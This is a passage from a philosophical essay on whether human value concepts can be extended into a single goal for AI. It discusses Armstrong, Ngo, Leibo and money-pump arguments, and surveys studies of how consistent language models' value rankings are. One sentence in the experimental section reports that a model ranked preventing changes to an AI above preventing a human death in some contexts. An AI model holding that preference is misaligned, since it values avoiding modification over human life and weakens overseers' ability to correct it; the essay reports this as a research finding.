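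In Armstrong's toy example, a program gets a reward for pictures labelled "happy". At first, every happy picture shows a smiling person and has the word "happy" written on it, so the program doesn't need to distinguish the two. Once it learns to change the writing, it can produce a picture of a miserable person with "happy" written underneath, and its old goal doesn't determine whether this counts as happy. Armstrong wants the program to detect this ambiguity and generate both interpretations of the goal as candidates.

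Sometimes there is only one natural way to extend a concept. He thinks this is true of energy in the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, but temperature has at least two descendants, the physicist's quantity and the way warmth feels to us. His moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he calls a relatively straight line. It may look straight partly because we are at the end of it, just as each group of islanders thought its own use of "bird" continued the old one.

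Asking people may be an unreliable way to choose between candidates, because their answers to a new case could depend on which cases they met first, as the islanders' did. Armstrong is therefore right not to rely on it for this problem. He says that many readers think his method depends on asking people, but he calls this "a practical stopgap for current systems".

He prefers to be conservative across the candidates. He says that nobody has a definite view about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that very few of the possible answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. He mentions a rough method, adding the logarithms of the different values instead of the values themselves. This makes a large gain on one value count for less if another value is close to zero.

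It also solves the problem of units. Multiplying all the daughter's scores by ten adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the order of the options stays the same. Adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the scores. The products are 18 for the nursing home, 36 for the flat and 9 for the house, so the flat ranks first whatever scale the doctor and the daughter use.

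But the result depends on where each scale starts. If the daughter counts from 10 instead of 0, her scores become 12, 16 and 19. The products are then 108, 96 and 19, so the nursing home scores highest. The method therefore needs a natural zero for each value, and freedom may not have one, even if safety does. Armstrong calls the conservative mixture a placeholder and says it fails for directly opposed values, such as a wish for people to flourish and a wish for them to suffer.

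Armstrong doesn't think there is a "true essence of human value" to find, and he is looking for a family of acceptable extensions rather than a unique one. This makes his approach more plausible than the others, because it can succeed even if usage fits many rankings. It still needs a way to tell which extensions are acceptable. Armstrong acknowledges that this judgment also depends on our values, so people would have to extend the concept of an acceptable outcome along with their other concepts.

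### Doing without a single goal

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and defends what he calls moral indefinability, the view that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every dilemma while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. People's moral intuitions developed to help them live in small groups, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, so we shouldn't expect principles based on those intuitions to give consistent answers about the far future. For example, most people think killing children is terrible and choosing not to have any is fine. But they also think human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened only because everyone chose not to have children.

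Ngo would rather accept a theory with gaps than give up such intuitions. He also considers theories that apply one set of principles when few lives are at stake and another when many are. In Wilson's terms, the switch between them would be a boundary, but it looks much more arbitrary than the boundary of the Brinell test. That boundary depends on how materials behave, and nothing comparable seems to happen when the number of lives reaches, say, a million.

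Ngo concludes that we should aim for lots of good things without trying to maximise any exact measure of them. This is sensible advice for choosing between a famine and a good harvest, but it doesn't help much with choosing between two good futures that different patches rank differently. Ngo accepts that some of these questions may never have an answer. His argument also relies heavily on the failure of theories so far and, as he concedes, secular ethics is still young.

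One could also drop the single goal and keep the local standards, as Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and several colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2025. They doubt that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics even under ideal conditions, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. They propose that an AI system learn what is appropriate in each context and community and keep adjusting as norms change, while institutions at several levels manage the conflicts that remain.

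This approach takes usage as it is, and it would let a system judge races by equal rules and family meals by need. It runs into difficulty when two sets of norms apply to one decision. The farmer's daughter and son belong to the same family, and each can appeal to a good standard. An institution such as a court can settle their dispute, but it needs a way to decide that local norms don't supply. Leibo and his colleagues could reply that people need a procedure they can live with, not a correct ranking. That seems right for the farm, but it is less reassuring where one community's norms permit it to harm people who had no say in them.

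### Can the trustees be made to pay?

According to a well-known argument, anyone without a single consistent ranking is irrational. Suppose the trustees have a plan for the hospice. A builder offers to swap it for the library, and they accept because they think the library is better. He then offers the nursing school in place of the library, and they accept again. Finally, he offers to bring back the hospice for £1,000, and they pay because they think the hospice is better than the nursing school even after the fee. They now have the plan they started with and £1,000 less.

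Trustees who know the offers in advance can avoid this trap. They can see they would pay to return to the hospice at the end, so accepting the second swap means ending up with the hospice minus £1,000. They prefer the library to that, so they stop after the first swap.

Gustafsson describes another version that works on people who look ahead. The builder announces three offers, and he will make each one only if the trustees have refused the one before:

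1. Pay £1,000 and keep the hospice for good.
2. Take the nursing school for no fee.
3. Take the library for no fee.

The trustees start by thinking about the last of the three offers. They would accept it, because they prefer the library to the hospice. Refusing the second offer would therefore get them the library, but they prefer the nursing school to the library, so they would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would get them the nursing school. They prefer the hospice minus £1,000 to that, so they accept the first offer and pay £1,000 to keep the hospice, which they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

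The trustees can lose £1,000 even if their three judgments belong to different patches and they respect every boundary. A defender of patches might reply that the boundaries prevent the loss, as they prevented a contradiction when one engineer called the tile harder and another called the rubber harder. But the engineers avoided a contradiction by not combining their results, and the builder doesn't need the trustees to combine anything. For each of his offers, they compare two projects by the standard that suits that comparison.

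The defender could say instead that the context changes the outcome. Building a hospice is a betrayal if the trustees turned down the library that the woman wanted, but not if they turned down a nursing school. If these count as two different outcomes, the trustees' preferences don't form a cycle. Gustafsson considers a general form of this reply and objects that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, no series of choices could be irrational. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

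The trustees may well satisfy that condition, because betraying someone is a reasonable thing to care about. But once the description of each outcome includes the betrayal, a single ranking can fit all the trustees' judgments, so the reply no longer supports the patches. The boundary reply therefore either fails to prevent the loss or allows the single ranking it was meant to do without. That ranking would be of limited use, though, because it would contain a separate entry for each context and no guidance about new ones.

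As a better defence, the trustees could resolve never to pay for a project they can have for nothing, and stick to this whatever their preferences between two projects. *Money Pump with Foresight*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, considers this kind of resolute choice, and also questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he assumes that only the options a person can still reach should affect what she chooses, while a resolute person is also guided by her earlier plans. But many human institutions work this way. For example, a court usually refuses to reopen a case it has decided, even if a new judge would have preferred the other verdict. Such rules are a kind of translation principle, because they carry information about past decisions from one patch to the next.

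Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument can't supply the missing goal. It gives the trustees a reason to get rid of their cycle, but any of the three rankings they could reach by reflection would do this equally well. The argument is about how a rational agent's preferences ought to be arranged, so it isn't evidence that people's usage already contains such an arrangement. Avoiding cycles also doesn't produce a complete ranking, since the trustees could decide that they can't compare the three projects. Gustafsson has a separate argument against leaving such gaps.

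### Can language models fill the gaps?

Language models learn from so many human judgments that they might find a pattern in usage that people have missed. Queloz discusses a reason for optimism from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who speaks of a "relatively simple web of truth". If all truths are connected, a model could fill gaps by inference and reject a false claim because it clashes with many others.

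Queloz accepts this for geography but not for values, because he doubts that truths about values form such a web. He discusses a model called Kaleido, whose training data covers about 218,000 values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. For the case of lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido can list honesty on one side and the friend's well-being on the other. Queloz thinks the person who has to act must still judge which matters more to her.

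His contrast is too sharp if it means that models can't fill any gaps in value judgments. If people think it wrong to steal a bicycle, a model can safely infer that they think it wrong to steal a scooter. If value words are patchworks, inferences like this should be reliable within a patch but less reliable when a model has to weigh one patch against another.

Experiments on models fit this expectation fairly well, though they don't test it directly. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, and found that the choices fitted a coherent scale of value, more closely in larger models. Rewording or translating the questions made little difference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, but also varied the task, so that a model might have to choose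 while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog.

The overall order of outcomes hardly changed across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Yet about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post.

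So the models' preferences are consistent on comparisons that nearly everybody makes the same way, such as choosing to save a life over receiving money. Their exchange rates, which anyone combining the doctor's scores with the daughter's would need, are much less stable. Still, Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wanted. A person writing for Reddit might also adapt her opinions to her readers.

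In a different experiment, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in models' judgements. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using examples of seven kinds, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each model received twelve complete sets of comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that it followed the ranking with a probability of at least 50% on every pair. The probability was at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping which wrong came first in the question changed the result in 26 of 30 cases.

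When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how averaging can do this. The figures are the probabilities that a model judges the first wrong in each pair to be worse:

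| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The choices in each set form a cycle, but the averages give the ranking A, B, C. Someone who averaged human judgments from different patches could make the same mistake and report a single goal that appears in none of the patches.

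It is not quite fair to compare the models' worse results with those of the 28 people who all passed a similar test. Wasson and colleagues could read a model's probabilities directly and count even tiny violations, but researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices and can miss small violations. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and might do better if allowed to reason. The order of two sentences is not a patch, since no one would defend it as a reason to judge a wrong more harshly. Much of the instability that Wasson and colleagues found is therefore a defect in the models rather than a reflection of how people use moral words.

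Two other studies provide a little more evidence. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that models' value preferences were inconsistent across responses of different lengths. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave stable answers to mathematical problems but changed their answers to over half the questions in a subjective task when asked five times. This matches Queloz's contrast between the two kinds of domain, but the subjective task, predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, has little to do with ethics.

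If later models become perfectly consistent, that alone won't show that Queloz was wrong. A model might put the hospice first in every context, however anyone phrased the question, because its training happened to favour that ranking over the other two. To show that human usage determines the ranking, its makers would have to train models on the same judgments in different orders and from different starting points, and check whether they all put the hospice first.
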